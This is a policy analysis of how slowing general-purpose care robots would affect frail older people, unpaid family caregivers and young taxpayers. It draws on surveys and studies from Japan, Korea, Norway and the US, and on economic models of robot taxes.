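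Feeding robots address a more basic need. In *Usability and Functional Outcomes of the Obi3 Robotic Feeding Device*, Fairman, Osal and colleagues (2026) lent a robotic arm for a week to 15 people, including children, who could not feed themselves. The user chooses a food with a switch, and the arm scoops it up and brings it to the mouth. Their average score for difficulty feeding themselves fell from 3.8 to 0.6, and nobody was harmed. Such a large drop is plausible because the arm lifts the spoon for them. But the manufacturer ran the trial and devised the scale, there was no comparison group, and the trial excluded people whose cognitive impairment prevented them from taking part meaningfully.

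More adaptable feeding robots are at an earlier stage. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes one robot that two people used at home for five days, and a voice-controlled system that 11 older adults tried. At a forum in South Korea in October 2026, Tapomayukh Bhattacharjee of Cornell University presented a month-long home trial.

There is even less evidence about how lifting equipment affects residents. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* found that after long use of transfer equipment, care workers spoke more often to the person they were lifting, and both smiled more. This was a case study, so it shows only what can happen when a care worker no longer strains under someone's weight.

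### What older Koreans want from robots

In September 2026 Kyung Hee University surveyed 104 South Koreans aged 65 or over who were living in the community, and Professor Kim Young-sun presented the results at the October forum. According to The Korea Daily, respondents put safety first. Of those surveyed, 32.7% chose a safety check while bathing or using the toilet. Help getting to the bathroom at night was chosen by 30.8%, and the same share chose help with the dangers of cognitive decline, such as wandering or leaving the gas on.

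Some of this doesn't require a general-purpose robot. A sensor can detect that the gas is on or that someone has been in the bathroom too long. But if someone falls, a sensor can only call for help. Steadying a person on the way to the bathroom at night requires a machine that can move around a cluttered home and touch people safely.

Respondents' most common worry, at 41.3%, was that the robot would be hard to use. 31.7% worried about a robot touching their body, and 29.8% worried that fewer people would come to see them. Even if the university had chosen people at random, each of these percentages could easily be off by nine points in a sample this size. The respondents were also not necessarily frail, and someone who can still bathe alone may feel differently about being touched by a robot after waiting six months for a care worker.

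### The case that frail people would lose little

In fieldwork on robots in Japanese elder care, the anthropologist James Wright found that they added work for staff, who had to fetch each machine, set it up, watch it and put it away. Even in a trial designed to keep staff involvement low, PARO needed a care worker to bring it out, announce it, step in if one resident monopolised it, and take it away after an hour.

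*Retaining Healthcare Workers* describes a study in which nurses who spent more effort keeping robots running also reported more time pressure and more missed care. *Robotic Care Equipment Improves Communication between Care Recipient and Caregiver* reports that about half of the Japanese facilities that have adopted robotic care equipment do not seem to use it effectively. If general-purpose robots had similar problems, slowing their adoption would spare nursing homes some expensive purchases that bring little benefit.

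The philosophers Robert and Linda Sparrow raise a different objection, that care by machines deprives older people of human contact. This would be true even if the robots worked perfectly. For some residents, the care worker who washes them is the only person who touches them or asks how they slept. A manager short of money may cut a staff visit for each task a robot takes over, leaving residents clean and fed but alone. In their view, a robot that chats while it works does not solve this, because it can only act as though it cares about the resident.

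In a Japanese government survey cited by Eggleston and colleagues, 32% of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced their visits to residents' rooms. Residents who used to wake whenever someone opened the door may welcome fewer visits, but those who lie awake hoping for company will not.

Japan's staffing rule would protect residents less than it seems to. A custodial home with 60 residents has about 50 care workers and nurses on average, but the law requires only 20. Such a home could lose more than half of these staff and still comply. If robots led to cuts on that scale, slowing the robots might leave some residents better off.

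### When the alternative is nobody

The Sparrows' objection is strongest where a robot replaces a person who would otherwise have come. In a country short of care workers, nobody is available for many of the hours when older people need help. A woman who needs the toilet at night and has no one to call does not lose a human visit when a robot helps her. She might lose one later if her daughter decides to visit less often. That risk is a weak reason to leave her without help at night, though it does justify protecting visits.

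Robots also don't always displace human carers. Lee and colleagues found that as robots took on more of certain tasks, care workers shifted their effort towards work that depends on human touch, and the 2017 study found no sign that homes with robots had cut their care staff. But these homes used robots when workers were hard to find. A manager with cheap, capable humanoids and a tight budget might behave differently, so this evidence answers the objection only for today's robots.

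Some older people would also rather have a machine than a person help with certain tasks. A feeding arm lets them choose what to eat next and how fast, even when care staff have other residents to feed. Using the toilet is even more private. *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain* describes the Care Bidet, which detects urine and faeces, flushes them away, and washes and dries the user. People who hate having a family member clean them may find this a relief.

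Robots raise privacy problems too, since they need cameras or other sensors to do intimate work. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of an AI companion robot in which 17 older people in London and eight patients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka liked the idea of company but worried about their data and about the robot replacing human contact. People can reasonably disagree about whether a robot or a human carer is more intrusive, which is an argument for letting each person choose, provided that those who refuse a robot still get care. Slowing robots takes that choice away from people who would accept one, and a nursing home that offers only robots also leaves its residents without a choice.

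### Losses now and losses later

Most of the benefits researchers have measured come from machines that do one job. A limit on general-purpose robots would leave bed sensors, lifts, feeding arms and robot seals on sale, so frail people would keep the lower rates of ulcers and restraint use that Lee and colleagues found. But a legislature could accidentally take those benefits away if it wrote a tax or licence broad enough to cover every care robot.

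Over the next few years, the more likely loss for frail older people is staff time. Japan hopes to have robots by 2030 that can serve meals and tidy rooms. If they worked reliably, they could free care workers to help people bathe. The Japanese nursing home studies make this plausible, but they did not test such robots, and Wright's fieldwork gives reason to expect less than the makers promise.

The greatest potential loss is hands-on help from a robot that can wash, dress and lift a frail person without a care worker present. No such robot is ready for ordinary use. At the October forum, Tamon Miyake of Waseda University presented research in which humanoids changed people's posture and dressed them, but these demonstrations are far from routine work in a nursing home, such as a night shift. A limit that ended before 2030 would therefore probably do frail people little harm. If a limit lasted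 through the 2030s and these machines came to work well, frail people could lose a great deal, and those living alone would be affected first.

A limit on general-purpose robots would also affect frail people more as exempt machines gained new abilities. A maker might start with a machine that only lifts a frail woman, then add the ability to dress her and later to help her in the bathroom. Each new task would make the machine more useful to her, but would also bring it closer to the legal definition of a general-purpose robot. A limit that barely affected her when it passed could eventually keep the machine out of her home, even if the wording of the law never changed.

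## Unpaid family caregivers, most of them women

When there aren't enough care workers, the agency might call a family to say that nobody can come on Thursday. If the person who needs help lives with a husband or wife, the spouse usually does the extra work. Otherwise a daughter or son who lives nearby may do it, at first in the evenings and later, if the shortage persists, during hours taken from a job. In the town with a fixed fee, relatives covered 90 of the 150 missing hours.

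In October 2025, the Japanese trade union confederation Rengo asked 1,000 people aged 40 or over about higher charges for users of care. Their most common concern was that families would have to do more, according to Rengo's *老後のくらし方に関する意識調査2025*. The second most common was that users would have to go without services.

### Who the caregivers are

In its Employment Status Survey, *令和４年就業構造基本調査* (2023), Japan's Statistics Bureau counted 6.29 million people giving care in 2022. About 3.95 million of them, or 63%, were women.

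In its 2025 Comprehensive Survey of Living Conditions, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare asked people certified as needing help, and living at home, who their main caregiver was. For 22.5% it was a spouse in the same household, for 18.2% a child and for 4.2% a child's spouse. Another 13.4% relied mainly on family living elsewhere and 16% on a paid provider, while nearly a quarter of the answers were missing. Women made up 63.5% of the main caregivers who lived with the person they cared for and 66.9% of the family caregivers who lived elsewhere.

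Spouses do much of the most intensive work. Of the live-in caregivers who gave care almost all day, 64.6% were spouses and 28.9% were children. About half of all live-in caregivers helped only when necessary, but at the highest care level, 54% gave care almost all day.

Daughters-in-law, once expected to look after their husbands' parents, are becoming less common as caregivers in Japan. Children's spouses were the main caregivers for 5.4% of people receiving care in 2022 and 4.2% in 2025. Their share of the caregivers who were busy almost all day fell from 8.2% to 4.9%, but that comparison is less reliable because it rests on fewer responses. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare had about 5,000 usable care questionnaires (*2025（令和７）年 国民生活基礎調査の結果を公表します*, 2026), and only a few hundred of them would have involved a live-in caregiver who was busy almost all day. The ministry's summary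 groups daughters with sons, so it does not show how they divide the work.

Many caregivers are old themselves. One in five live-in caregivers in Japan is 80 or over. In 37.1% of live-in pairs, both the caregiver and the person receiving care are at least 75. That share is about twice what it was in 2001 and, according to *Elderly Caregivers Increasingly Common in Japanese Households*, the highest on record. Frail older people and unpaid caregivers are therefore overlapping groups. An 82-year-old woman who lifts her husband because nobody else will may hurt her back, leaving both of them in need of care with nobody in the household to provide it.

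Families also have fewer people to call on than they used to. In 2001, 32.5% of Japanese households that included someone certified as needing help had three generations living together. By 2025 only 9% did, and the share in which the person lived alone had risen from 15.7% to 33.2%.

The American figures are much larger, partly because they include friends and neighbours and anyone who helped at some point in the year. AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America's 63 Million Family Caregivers* (2025) presents a survey by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, and the National Alliance for Caregiving. AARP counts 63 million caregivers, 59 million of whom care for adults. About 37 million of those 59 million give care in any one month, according to AHCA/NCAL's *AARP Releases Report on Family Caregivers’ Contribution*, a notice from the nursing home industry's trade association.

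According to the Medicare Rights Center's *As Family Caregiving Grows, So Does the Need for Reform* (2025), 61% of American caregivers are women, and the average caregiver is 51 and gives 27 hours of care a week. AARP's *Family Caregiving in US 2025* reports that people caring for someone aged 50 or over average 26 hours a week, up from 22 in 2020, and that three-quarters of them live with that person or within 20 minutes of them.

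*10% of U.S. adults care for aging parent, Pew finds* (2026) reports that in a September 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 10% of U.S. adults said they were caregivers for a parent aged 65 or over and 3% for a spouse or partner of that age. Kim Parker of Pew adds that, among people with an aging parent, spouse or partner, those with lower incomes were much more likely to be caregivers. So if paid care ran short, families who could not have afforded an early robot would probably do much of the extra work.

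Norway has far more public care than the United States. Even so, about 800,000 people there, or 15 to 18% of adults, look after someone close to them, according to *Walking a Foggy Path*, a study of rural families caring for people with cancer. Their combined work equals 136,000 full-time posts, or about a sixth of a post each. AARP equates American caregivers' hours with 23.8 million full-time workers, which works out to about two-fifths of a post each. The comparison is rough because the two countries define care differently.

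Women provide most of the care that public services don't, even where those services do a lot. *Frail parents and adult children’s life-satisfaction* reports that daughters tend to give more care than sons across European countries with very different mixes of family and public care.

### Leaving a job to give care

Japan's Statistics Bureau found that 106,000 people left a job to care for or nurse a relative in the year before its 2022 survey. Women were 63% of caregivers but 75% (about 80,000) of those who left. Relative to the number of working caregivers of each sex, women left at roughly twice the rate of men. At the time of the survey, 83,000 of the 106,000 had no job.

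The number of people leaving work each year to give care fell from 145,000 in 2007 to 99,000 in 2017, then rose slightly. This is far fewer than the 3.65 million people who combine a job with caregiving, but it counts only one year's departures. Another 728,000 people without jobs said they did not want one because they were caring for or nursing someone. Some of them may have left work many years earlier, and others may never have had a job.

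A shortage of care is therefore more likely to affect how much people work and how well they sleep than whether they have a job. The best evidence for this comes from Norway.

### What more home care did for Norwegian daughters

Comparing caregivers with other women can mislead, because someone with a poor job or poor health may be more willing to take on a parent's care. Løken, Lundberg and Riise (2017), in *Lifting the Burden*, avoided much of this problem by studying a reform. From 1998 Norway's central government gave municipalities grants to expand home care, and those that had offered the least expanded the most. The economists used national registers to compare changes in daughters' work between municipalities that had started with little home care and those that had started with more.

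Løken and colleagues concentrated on daughters who had one surviving parent, aged at least 80, and no siblings to share the work with. Before the reform, 13% of these women took a sickness absence of more than 16 days in a given year. From 2001 onward, the reform cut that share by a further 2.6 percentage points if the parent's municipality had started with coverage 10 points lower. The researchers put this at 6.3 fewer insured days off work a year. The daughters also became more likely to earn as much as a full-time job pays.

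The reform had no clear effect on whether daughters had a job, drew a disability pension or moved to another municipality. It also did not affect sons' work or parents' chances of dying within a year.

Norwegian sick leave is for a person's own illness and requires a doctor's certificate. So caregiving may have made some daughters ill, or doctors may have signed them off so they had time to provide care. Employers generally didn't have to allow more than ten days of unpaid leave a year for looking after a parent. In countries with less generous sick pay, the same strain might appear as shorter working hours or lost sleep, which would be harder for researchers to find in records.

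Løken and colleagues also checked groups of daughters who should not have been affected. Those whose parents were both alive, or whose surviving parent was aged 60 to 74, showed no change. Daughters with no living parents seemed to take somewhat less sick leave, but the result disappeared when the economists removed women with one elderly parent-in-law, apparently because some daughters-in-law had been giving care too.

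The estimates shrank when the economists added the municipalities with the highest and lowest starting coverage, or when they treated 1997 as a normal year even though people already knew the reform was coming. They also caution against assuming that other countries would see the same effects.

Gautun and Bratt (2016), in *Caring too much?*, reached a different conclusion about home care. They surveyed 529 Norwegian employees aged 45 to 65. Those with a frail parent in a nursing home missed less work, especially daughters, but those whose parent received home care did not. The survey covered only one point in time, and families probably turn to home care when a parent is already getting worse, which would hide any benefit.

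The two results may be compatible. Much of the 1998 expansion went into adapted apartments, and the government wanted every municipality to be able to offer help day and night. That is closer to a nursing home than to a nurse's half-hour home visit. A daughter can probably work a full day if she knows someone will respond when her mother falls, but a short morning visit does not give her that assurance.

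Slowing robots would limit care, whereas Norway's reform expanded it. If the reform's effects ran in reverse, only daughters without siblings would lose much working time. The studies that Løken and colleagues review also suggest that when governments expand home care, families reduce their own care only modestly or not at all. If families responded as little to a shortage, the assumption that they replace 60% of missing care would be too high. If they replaced 30%, relatives in the fixed-fee town would provide 45 hours instead of 90, and 105 hours would go unmet instead of 60. But families may well respond more to a shortage that leaves a parent unwashed than to an expansion of care.

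Even a short delay could have lasting effects on a caregiver's career. Spiess and Schneider, whose work Løken and colleagues cite, found that people worked fewer paid hours after they started giving care and did not return to longer hours when the caregiving ended. A 56-year-old woman who goes part-time because of a two-year care shortage may stay part-time until she retires.

### Two ways to value an unpaid hour

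One way to value family care is by what it would cost to hire someone else to do it. AARP's *Economic Value of Family Caregiving Reaches $1 Trillion Dollars Annually* (2026) multiplies 49.5 billion hours a year by $20.41 an hour to get $1.01 trillion. The other way is to count the wages caregivers give up.

The two methods can give very different results for the same work. Suppose three Americans each give 26 hours of care a week, every week of the year. The first is a retired husband. The second is a daughter who has given up 10 hours a week of shop work that paid $15 an hour. The third is a daughter who has given up 26 hours a week of accounting work that paid $60 an hour.

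| Caregiver | Cost of a replacement, per year | Wages given up, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Retired husband | $27,600 | $0 |
| Daughter, shop worker | $27,600 | $7,800 |
| Daughter, accountant | $27,600 | $81,100 |

Counting only lost wages puts no value on the husband's work, although he may be exhausted. It also puts a lower value on care by people with low pay, many of them women, and can leave out later losses, such as a smaller pension or a missed promotion. Using the cost of a replacement avoids these problems but assumes that someone is available to hire. When a fixed fee keeps care workers scarce, a family may be unable to find anyone at $20 an hour.

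Replacement cost also rises when care gets more expensive, even if families provide no more hours of it. AARP's hourly value rose from $16.59 to $20.41, partly because care workers' pay rose. At the old value, the same 49.5 billion hours would have been worth about $820 billion. If slowing robots pushed up the price of care, the estimated value of family care would rise too, but not all of the increase would reflect extra work.

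In the fixed-fee town, the insurance scheme saved $3,000 a week when the robots disappeared. Relatives took on 90 hours of care, worth $1,800 at the scheme's fee of $20 an hour. If a third of those hours came out of jobs paying $30 an hour, the relatives lost $900 in wages and 60 hours of rest or other unpaid time. By either measure, part of the scheme's saving is a cost that families now bear.

The most useful question for judging restraint on robots is what a caregiver would have done with the hour if a robot had taken over. The accountant might have gone back to work, so her lost pay is a reasonable guide to her loss. The husband might have slept, and neither column in the table measures what that sleep is worth to him.

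### Which tasks a robot could take over

Besides helping with things like bathing, 55% of American family caregivers carry out medical or nursing tasks, according to *New Data on Family Caregivers in the US* from CAPC, a centre that promotes palliative care. Family caregivers also cook, arrange appointments, argue with insurers and sit up with someone who is frightened.

Lifting is the task where a machine would most clearly help, especially when the caregiver is nearly as old as the person she lifts. A slowdown on robots would not affect single-purpose hoists, which might be enough beside a bed but are less useful when a man has slipped between the toilet and the wall. If a robot could reach him and lift him safely, his wife would not have to choose between hurting herself and waiting for an ambulance.

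At night, a bed sensor can save a caregiver from getting up just to check on her husband, but only a machine that could help him to the toilet would let her sleep. Such a machine might also mean that a daughter who lives an hour away doesn't have to stay the night.

Robots may manage cooking, laundry and tidying first. Medical tasks will probably take longer, because a mistake with a wound or an injection can do serious harm. Coordinating care doesn't require a robot, since software can already help book a visit or fill in a form.

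Calming a distressed parent is the hardest part of caregiving to hand over to a robot. A woman with dementia who asks at three in the morning where her late husband is may calm down only when she hears a voice she knows. A robot could keep her away from the stairs, but her daughter would still have to come to calm her.

The mix of these tasks depends on the illness. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare reports that dementia is the most common main reason for needing care across the country's five care levels, at 23.6%, but that stroke is the most common at the highest level, at 27.6%. Families caring for someone paralysed by a stroke could gain a great deal from a machine that lifts and turns people. Families caring for a parent who can walk but wanders out of the house need something that can detect trouble and persuade the parent to come back.

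How much a robot frees a caregiver also depends on whether she can leave the house. Suppose a daughter spends 8 hours a week lifting and washing her father, 6 on housework, 4 on phone calls and 8 just being in the house in case he falls. A robot that handled the lifting, washing and housework would take over 14 hours of tasks. But if nobody trusted it alone with him, she would still have to stay in the house for the last 8 hours, and might have to be there while it worked. She could rest more but could not easily take a job. Her working life would change most when the robot became safe enough for her to leave, so delaying that change would hurt her far more than delaying a robot that only cleans.

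### Would caregivers keep the time they saved?

Labour-saving machines do not always save labour, because people may come to expect more. A family with a washing machine may start to expect clean shirts every day. Similarly, once a robot can bathe a frail man twice a week, his relatives may feel that he should have a bath every day, and his daughter may spend the time she saved supervising the baths. She would also have to charge the robot, clean it and work out why it had stopped. James Wright saw care staff in Japan take on this sort of extra work, and a caregiver at home has no colleague to share it with.

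Research on paid care gives this objection some support. If families barely reduce their own care when public home care expands, they must be spending much of the time they save on other help, or the new services are meeting previously unmet needs. Bonsang, another economist whose work Løken and colleagues review, found that paid help with simple tasks replaces family care, but less so as the parent becomes more disabled. When parents received skilled nursing, families gave slightly more care, perhaps because someone has to let the nurse in and follow her instructions.

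But the daughters in Norway did work more after the reform and took less sick leave, so any new expectations they had of themselves did not use up all the time that home care gave them. A caregiver's life can also improve while the total hours of family care stay the same. If a robot handles the care at night and a daughter spends the hours she saves having lunch with her mother, she gives as much care as before but gets to sleep, which would be a gain even if she earned no more money.

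The pressure to use up the saved time could also come from outside the family. A care insurance scheme might pay for fewer visits to a household that it knew had a robot. The daughter would then spend the hours the robot had saved her filling in for the care worker, and the scheme would keep the money. She would then lose less from slowing robots than their abilities suggest, because she would never have had much of the benefit.

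## Young taxpayers

Relatives make up for missing care with their own time. Contributors and taxpayers pay for it only when a government decides to spend more, as one did when it raised the town's fixed fee to bring care workers back. Young people's share of that cost depends on how each country divides it.

### Who pays for long-term care

In Japan, taxes and premiums each cover half of what users don't pay themselves. According to Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, premiums from people aged 65 or over cover 23%, and premiums from people aged 40 to 64 cover 27%. The split follows the size of each age group. As Japan has aged, the younger group's share has fallen, and the ministry reports that it has been 27% since 2018, down from 33% in 2000.

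People under 40 pay no premium. The ministry's reason is that from about 40, people are more likely to need care because of an illness linked to aging, and their parents may need it too.

Employees in the middle group pay a percentage of their earnings. The Japan Health Insurance Association, which mainly covers people at smaller firms, charged 1.13% in 2008 and 1.82% in 2023, and has charged 1.62% since March 2026. Someone earning 340,000 yen a month pays 2,754 yen, and the employer pays the same. Many pensioners pay more. Yokohama's standard premium for residents aged 65 or over is 6,620 yen a month, though the poorest pay 1,323 yen and people with high incomes pay over 14,000 yen.

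Workers in Germany and South Korea pay long-term care insurance contributions from their first job. Germany set its contribution at 3.6% of pay in January 2025, and in most of the country employer and employee pay half each. Childless workers aged 23 or over pay another 0.6% themselves. A 30-year-old earning €4,000 a month therefore pays €96 if childless and €72 with one child. South Korea's rate will rise from about 0.94% of income in 2026 to 0.9994% in 2027, an increase that OhmyNews puts at 1,100 won a month for each household.

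The United States has no national contribution for long-term care. LTC News' *Medicare Costs Are Rising in 2026* (2025) explains that Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, covers only short-term skilled care. People who run out of money turn to Medicaid. Young Americans pay for Medicaid through federal and state taxes, so their payslips don't show a higher nursing home rate as a separate item.

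### What one fee increase cost each payer

Japan was not due to revise its care fees until 2027. In late 2025 the government decided to act sooner, because care workers still earned less than people in other industries and the health ministry's advisers reported a severe staff shortage. It raised fees by 2.03%, of which 1.95 percentage points went to pay from June 2026, according to the ministry. This increase funded the monthly rises of 10,000 to 19,000 yen for care workers.

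An increase like this reaches payslips in several steps. The ministry divides 27% of expected benefits among health insurers, charging employees' insurers according to their members' pay. Each insurer then sets a rate to raise its share and collects it with the health premium. Insurers pay based on estimates and settle the difference two years later, so workers can be charged for part of an increase well after care workers have received it.

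The association's rate rose from 1.59% to 1.62% in 2026, which cost the employee earning 340,000 yen another 51 yen a month. The fee increase may explain only some of the rise, since the rate also depends on how many people use care and how much members earn.

National totals give a better estimate. The health ministry's *介護給付費等実態統計月報* (2026) puts the cost of care, including users' charges and preventive services, at about 1,020 billion yen in one month of 2026. A 2.03% increase adds about 20.7 billion yen a month. If users pay a tenth of that, the rest is divided as follows.

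| Who pays | Extra cost per month |
|---|---|
| Each person aged 40 to 64, through premiums | about 120 yen, half of it from the employer if the person is an employee |
| Each person aged 65 or over, through premiums | about 120 yen |
| Each resident of any age, through taxes | about 75 yen |
| A user with average care costs who pays 10% | about 415 yen |

The last row covers people who need regular care, not preventive services. Some of them will pay less because Japan caps monthly charges, but a typical user still pays more of the increase than any contributor does.

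Slowing robots could require a larger increase. In the town with the higher fee, spending was about 8.5% above what it would have been with robots. The same increase in Japan would cost each person aged 40 to 64 about 500 yen a month in premiums, and each resident an average of about 320 yen in taxes. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the town's numbers are invented. If robots would otherwise have done half of all care work, the cost would be several times higher.

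Employers may not bear their half of the premium for long. A firm that pays more for each worker can recover the money by giving smaller pay rises, so the employee on 340,000 yen could eventually bear most of the employer's half too.

### Under 40, over 40 and not yet working

In Japan, a higher care premium affects a 50-year-old but not a 30-year-old, though both count as working-age taxpayers. The 30-year-old contributes through taxes, including consumption tax, which pensioners also pay. A ministry paper from November 2025 lists who should have to join the insurance scheme as an open question. If Japan lowered the starting age to 30, people in their thirties would pay more and current contributors would pay less, even if total spending stayed the same.

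The same paper asks whether more older people should pay 20 or 30% of their fees, and whether the rules should take account of their savings. According to a summary of the 2026 budget, the government also wants to stop working-age premium rates from rising and then lower them. If it did so while fees rose, the money would have to come from users, older contributors, taxes or borrowing.

Borrowing moves the cost to people who are still at school or not yet born. The tax-funded part of the 2026 fee increase is about 9.3 billion yen a month. If Japan borrowed all of it for ten years, it would owe about 1.1 trillion yen before interest, or roughly 9,000 yen per current resident. If the population shrank, each person would owe more. Even if a government lifted its limits on robots after a few years, later taxpayers could still be repaying the cost of care for people who died before those taxpayers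 started work.

Those later taxpayers could also benefit from slowing robots, which might save their lives if it prevented a catastrophe. But if the limits did nothing for safety, they would inherit the debt and get nothing in return.

### Would robots shrink the payroll base?

So far, slowing robots has cost contributors money. It could also protect them, because social insurance depends on wages and robots do not earn any. The association's rate is simply

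contribution rate = care levy ÷ members' total pay.

If robots reduced total pay by 5%, the levy rate would have to rise from 1.62% to about 1.71% to raise the same money. A 2.03% increase in the levy would bring the rate only to about 1.65%. A modest loss of wages could therefore cost contributors more than the 2026 fee increase did.

The evidence that robots reduce total pay is weaker than the formula might suggest. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports an estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that, in the United States between 1990 and 2007, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2% and wages by about 0.4%. Together these would cut total pay by roughly 0.6%, enough to raise a rate of 1.62% to 1.63%.

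Hötte, Theodorakopoulos and Koutroumpis (2022), in *Automation and Taxation*, studied tax revenue in 19 European countries from 1995 to 2016. Before 2008, revenue was lower where firms used more robots, after accounting for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all of them. The clearest fall was in revenue from taxes on capital. Revenue from taxes on labour, which include social insurance contributions, also seemed to fall, but that result could be due to chance. After 2008, the economists found no significant link between robots and revenue from any kind of tax.

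These estimates come from industrial robots, mostly in factories. Japan's target of 10 million AI robots would mean nearly 150 for every 1,000 workers, so scaling up the effect of one extra robot is a poor guide to the total effect. The effect also depends on the work robots do. A robot that does a packer's job can remove a wage from the tax base. One that helps a man to the toilet when no care worker is available doesn't remove a wage, and it might even add to the tax base if his daughter can then keep her full-time job.

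If general-purpose robots eventually replaced a large share of paid work, wage-based contributions would become a poor way to fund care, and slowing the robots would delay the problem. Governments could instead move more of the cost to taxes on profits or consumption. That would protect young workers without limiting robots, if governments could collect the new taxes.

### Robots and disability insurance

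Robots can reduce other public spending too. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) studied applications for Social Security Disability Insurance, a US federal programme for workers whose health keeps them from working. It compared changes in 557 local labour markets between 2004 and 2016.

A simple comparison could mislead because a local boom might lead firms to buy robots and also keep people in work. The economists therefore predicted each area's growth in robots from its mix of industries in 1970 and how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe between 1994 and 2004, neither of which could have been caused by a later boom in an American town.

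One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered disability applications by about 8 a year for every 100,000 working-age residents. The average area gained 2.32 robots per 1,000 workers, which meant about 35,000 fewer applications a year across the whole sample. Altindag and colleagues estimate that each year's avoided applications save about $3.4 billion in disability and Medicare costs, with a 95% confidence interval of $1.1 billion to $5.7 billion. These expected savings are spread over many years, since many applicants would have drawn benefits until retirement.

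Applications fell most among people aged 55 to 64, and more people of that age stayed in work. One likely explanation is that robots took over heavy or dangerous tasks before those tasks wore people out. The fall doesn't seem to have come with widespread local job losses, because the share of residents with jobs did not drop.

But four-fifths of new American robots in those years went to the car industry, so the result depends heavily on a few manufacturing areas. The fall in applications also appears only late in the period, and the economists found none when they ended their comparison in 2013. They also cite a Norwegian study in which manufacturing robots increased doctor-certified sick leave, which suggests that robots can have the opposite effect.

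If the American result applied to general-purpose robots, slowing them would raise disability spending, and workers pay for most of that spending through payroll taxes. The $3.4 billion is around $20 for each of about 160 million American workers. Care work strains the back, so lifting robots might produce a similar saving among care workers, but the study did not cover those workers.

### Why economists favour only a small robot tax

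A robot tax seems ideal for young taxpayers because it would slow the adoption of robots and raise money. One argument for it is that existing taxes favour robots over workers. Suppose a worker earns $100 a day and the employer owes another $15 in payroll tax, while a robot could do the job for $110. The firm would choose the robot even though the worker costs less before tax. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) defines a robot tax as a way to remove this advantage by taxing both kinds of work at about the same rate.

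*Should Robots be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) makes a different argument, based on inequality. Its model has routine workers, whom robots replace, and non-routine workers, whom robots make more productive. The government can see what people earn but not which kind of worker they are. If it gives generous support to people on low incomes, a highly paid worker can cut her hours and claim it too. A robot tax narrows the wage gap between the two groups, which makes cutting hours less attractive and lets the government give routine workers more. But the tax also leads firms to use fewer robots than would be efficient.

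In the model, workers choose an occupation when young and cannot change it later. A robot tax helps older routine workers who chose before robots became cheap. Promising the same help to the next generation would give it less reason to train for other work. In a 2020 version of the paper, the best tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the third, and zero once those older workers have retired. The economists' column for VoxEU gives rates of 7%, 3% and 1%.

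The robot tax mainly helps older workers, and many young people would bear its costs without needing its protection. In the model, the government would also be tempted at every later date to tax robots again to help the routine workers of that time, even though it had promised to stop.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar answer with fewer assumptions about how robots and people work together. They use measurements of how robots change wages at different income levels to estimate how far a tax on robots could usefully supplement income tax. According to Dizikes, the published paper puts the best tax at 1 to 3.7% of a robot's value. A draft from April 2022 gives 3.78 to 6.42%. The tax stays small because governments can already redistribute through income tax, and because taxing robots makes production less efficient. It may fall as robots spread,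 since each extra robot may then widen the wage gap less.

A 3.7% tax would add 370,000 yen to the price of a 10 million yen care robot. That might put off a few buyers, but it would do little to preserve AI's dependence on people. A tax meant to do that would have to be much higher, and it would have to be justified by the danger of AI, which neither group of economists included in its analysis. Their results show that inequality alone does not justify a high tax, but not that such a tax would be wrong.

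A high tax may also raise less revenue than expected. The model in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) illustrates that the more a tax discourages automation, the less there is left to tax. If it stops automation completely, it raises nothing. A cap also raises nothing unless the government sells the permits. Defining a robot for tax purposes is another problem, and some of the scholars cited in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consider it serious. South Korea's policy, which many people call the first robot tax, avoids taxing individual robots because it only changed a tax credit for investment in automation.

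In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, automation increases output and total tax revenue, so they also reject the popular idea, associated with Bill Gates, that governments need a robot tax to replace lost income tax. A care insurance scheme that can collect only from wages may not benefit unless the government passes on some of the extra revenue.

### Wages now, savings later

Slowing robots could also affect young people's earnings and the returns on their savings. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy of workers and retirees in which firms invest in ordinary capital and in AI capital, which can include robots. In general equilibrium, wages, interest rates and investment all adjust to one another.

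In the model, a 1% improvement in AI productivity raises wages by about 0.03%, the real interest rate by about 0.08% and the return on AI capital by about 0.43%. Consumption rises mainly among retirees, because they own more of the wealth. Slowing AI would therefore take more from retirees with savings than from young workers at first. Young people would lose returns later, when they had savings of their own.

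Yango also finds that workers' share of total income falls even as their wages rise. A 10% increase in AI capital would raise output by 1.38% but wages by only 0.35%. This may matter less for care insurance than it seems, since most of the cost of care is wages. If care workers' pay rose no faster than everyone else's, contributors could pay for the same hours of care without a higher contribution rate.

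The wage gain depends on the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers, which measures how readily firms switch between the two when their relative costs change. Wages rise if the elasticity is below about 3 and fall if it is higher. Yango uses 2 and considers values above 3 implausible on current evidence. But that evidence comes from machines that could do only some of a worker's tasks. Restraint would target general-purpose robots that could do nearly all of them. These robots would be much closer substitutes for workers, so the model's predicted wage gain is less certain for them, and slowing them could protect young workers' wages.

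### Where this leaves a 30-year-old

A Japanese 30-year-old would pay little at first if robots came more slowly. Assuming a permanent limit and the same increase in spending as in the town, she would pay about 320 yen a month more in tax. At 40 she would start paying another 250 yen in premiums if she were an employee, or up to 500 if her employer passed its half on to her. A German 30-year-old would pay higher contributions at once. During a short delay with fixed fees, both might pay slightly less than they would with robots.

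Her larger losses would probably come from gaps in care rather than from deductions on her payslip. If her parents are 60 now, they may need help in their eighties, when she is about 50 and has a job to lose. If a limit on robots were still in place then, she could lose far more through missed working hours than through premiums. If it lasted for fifty years, she might be frail and waiting for a care worker herself. If it ended in the early 2030s, she would have time to benefit from robots both as a carer and as someone who needs care.

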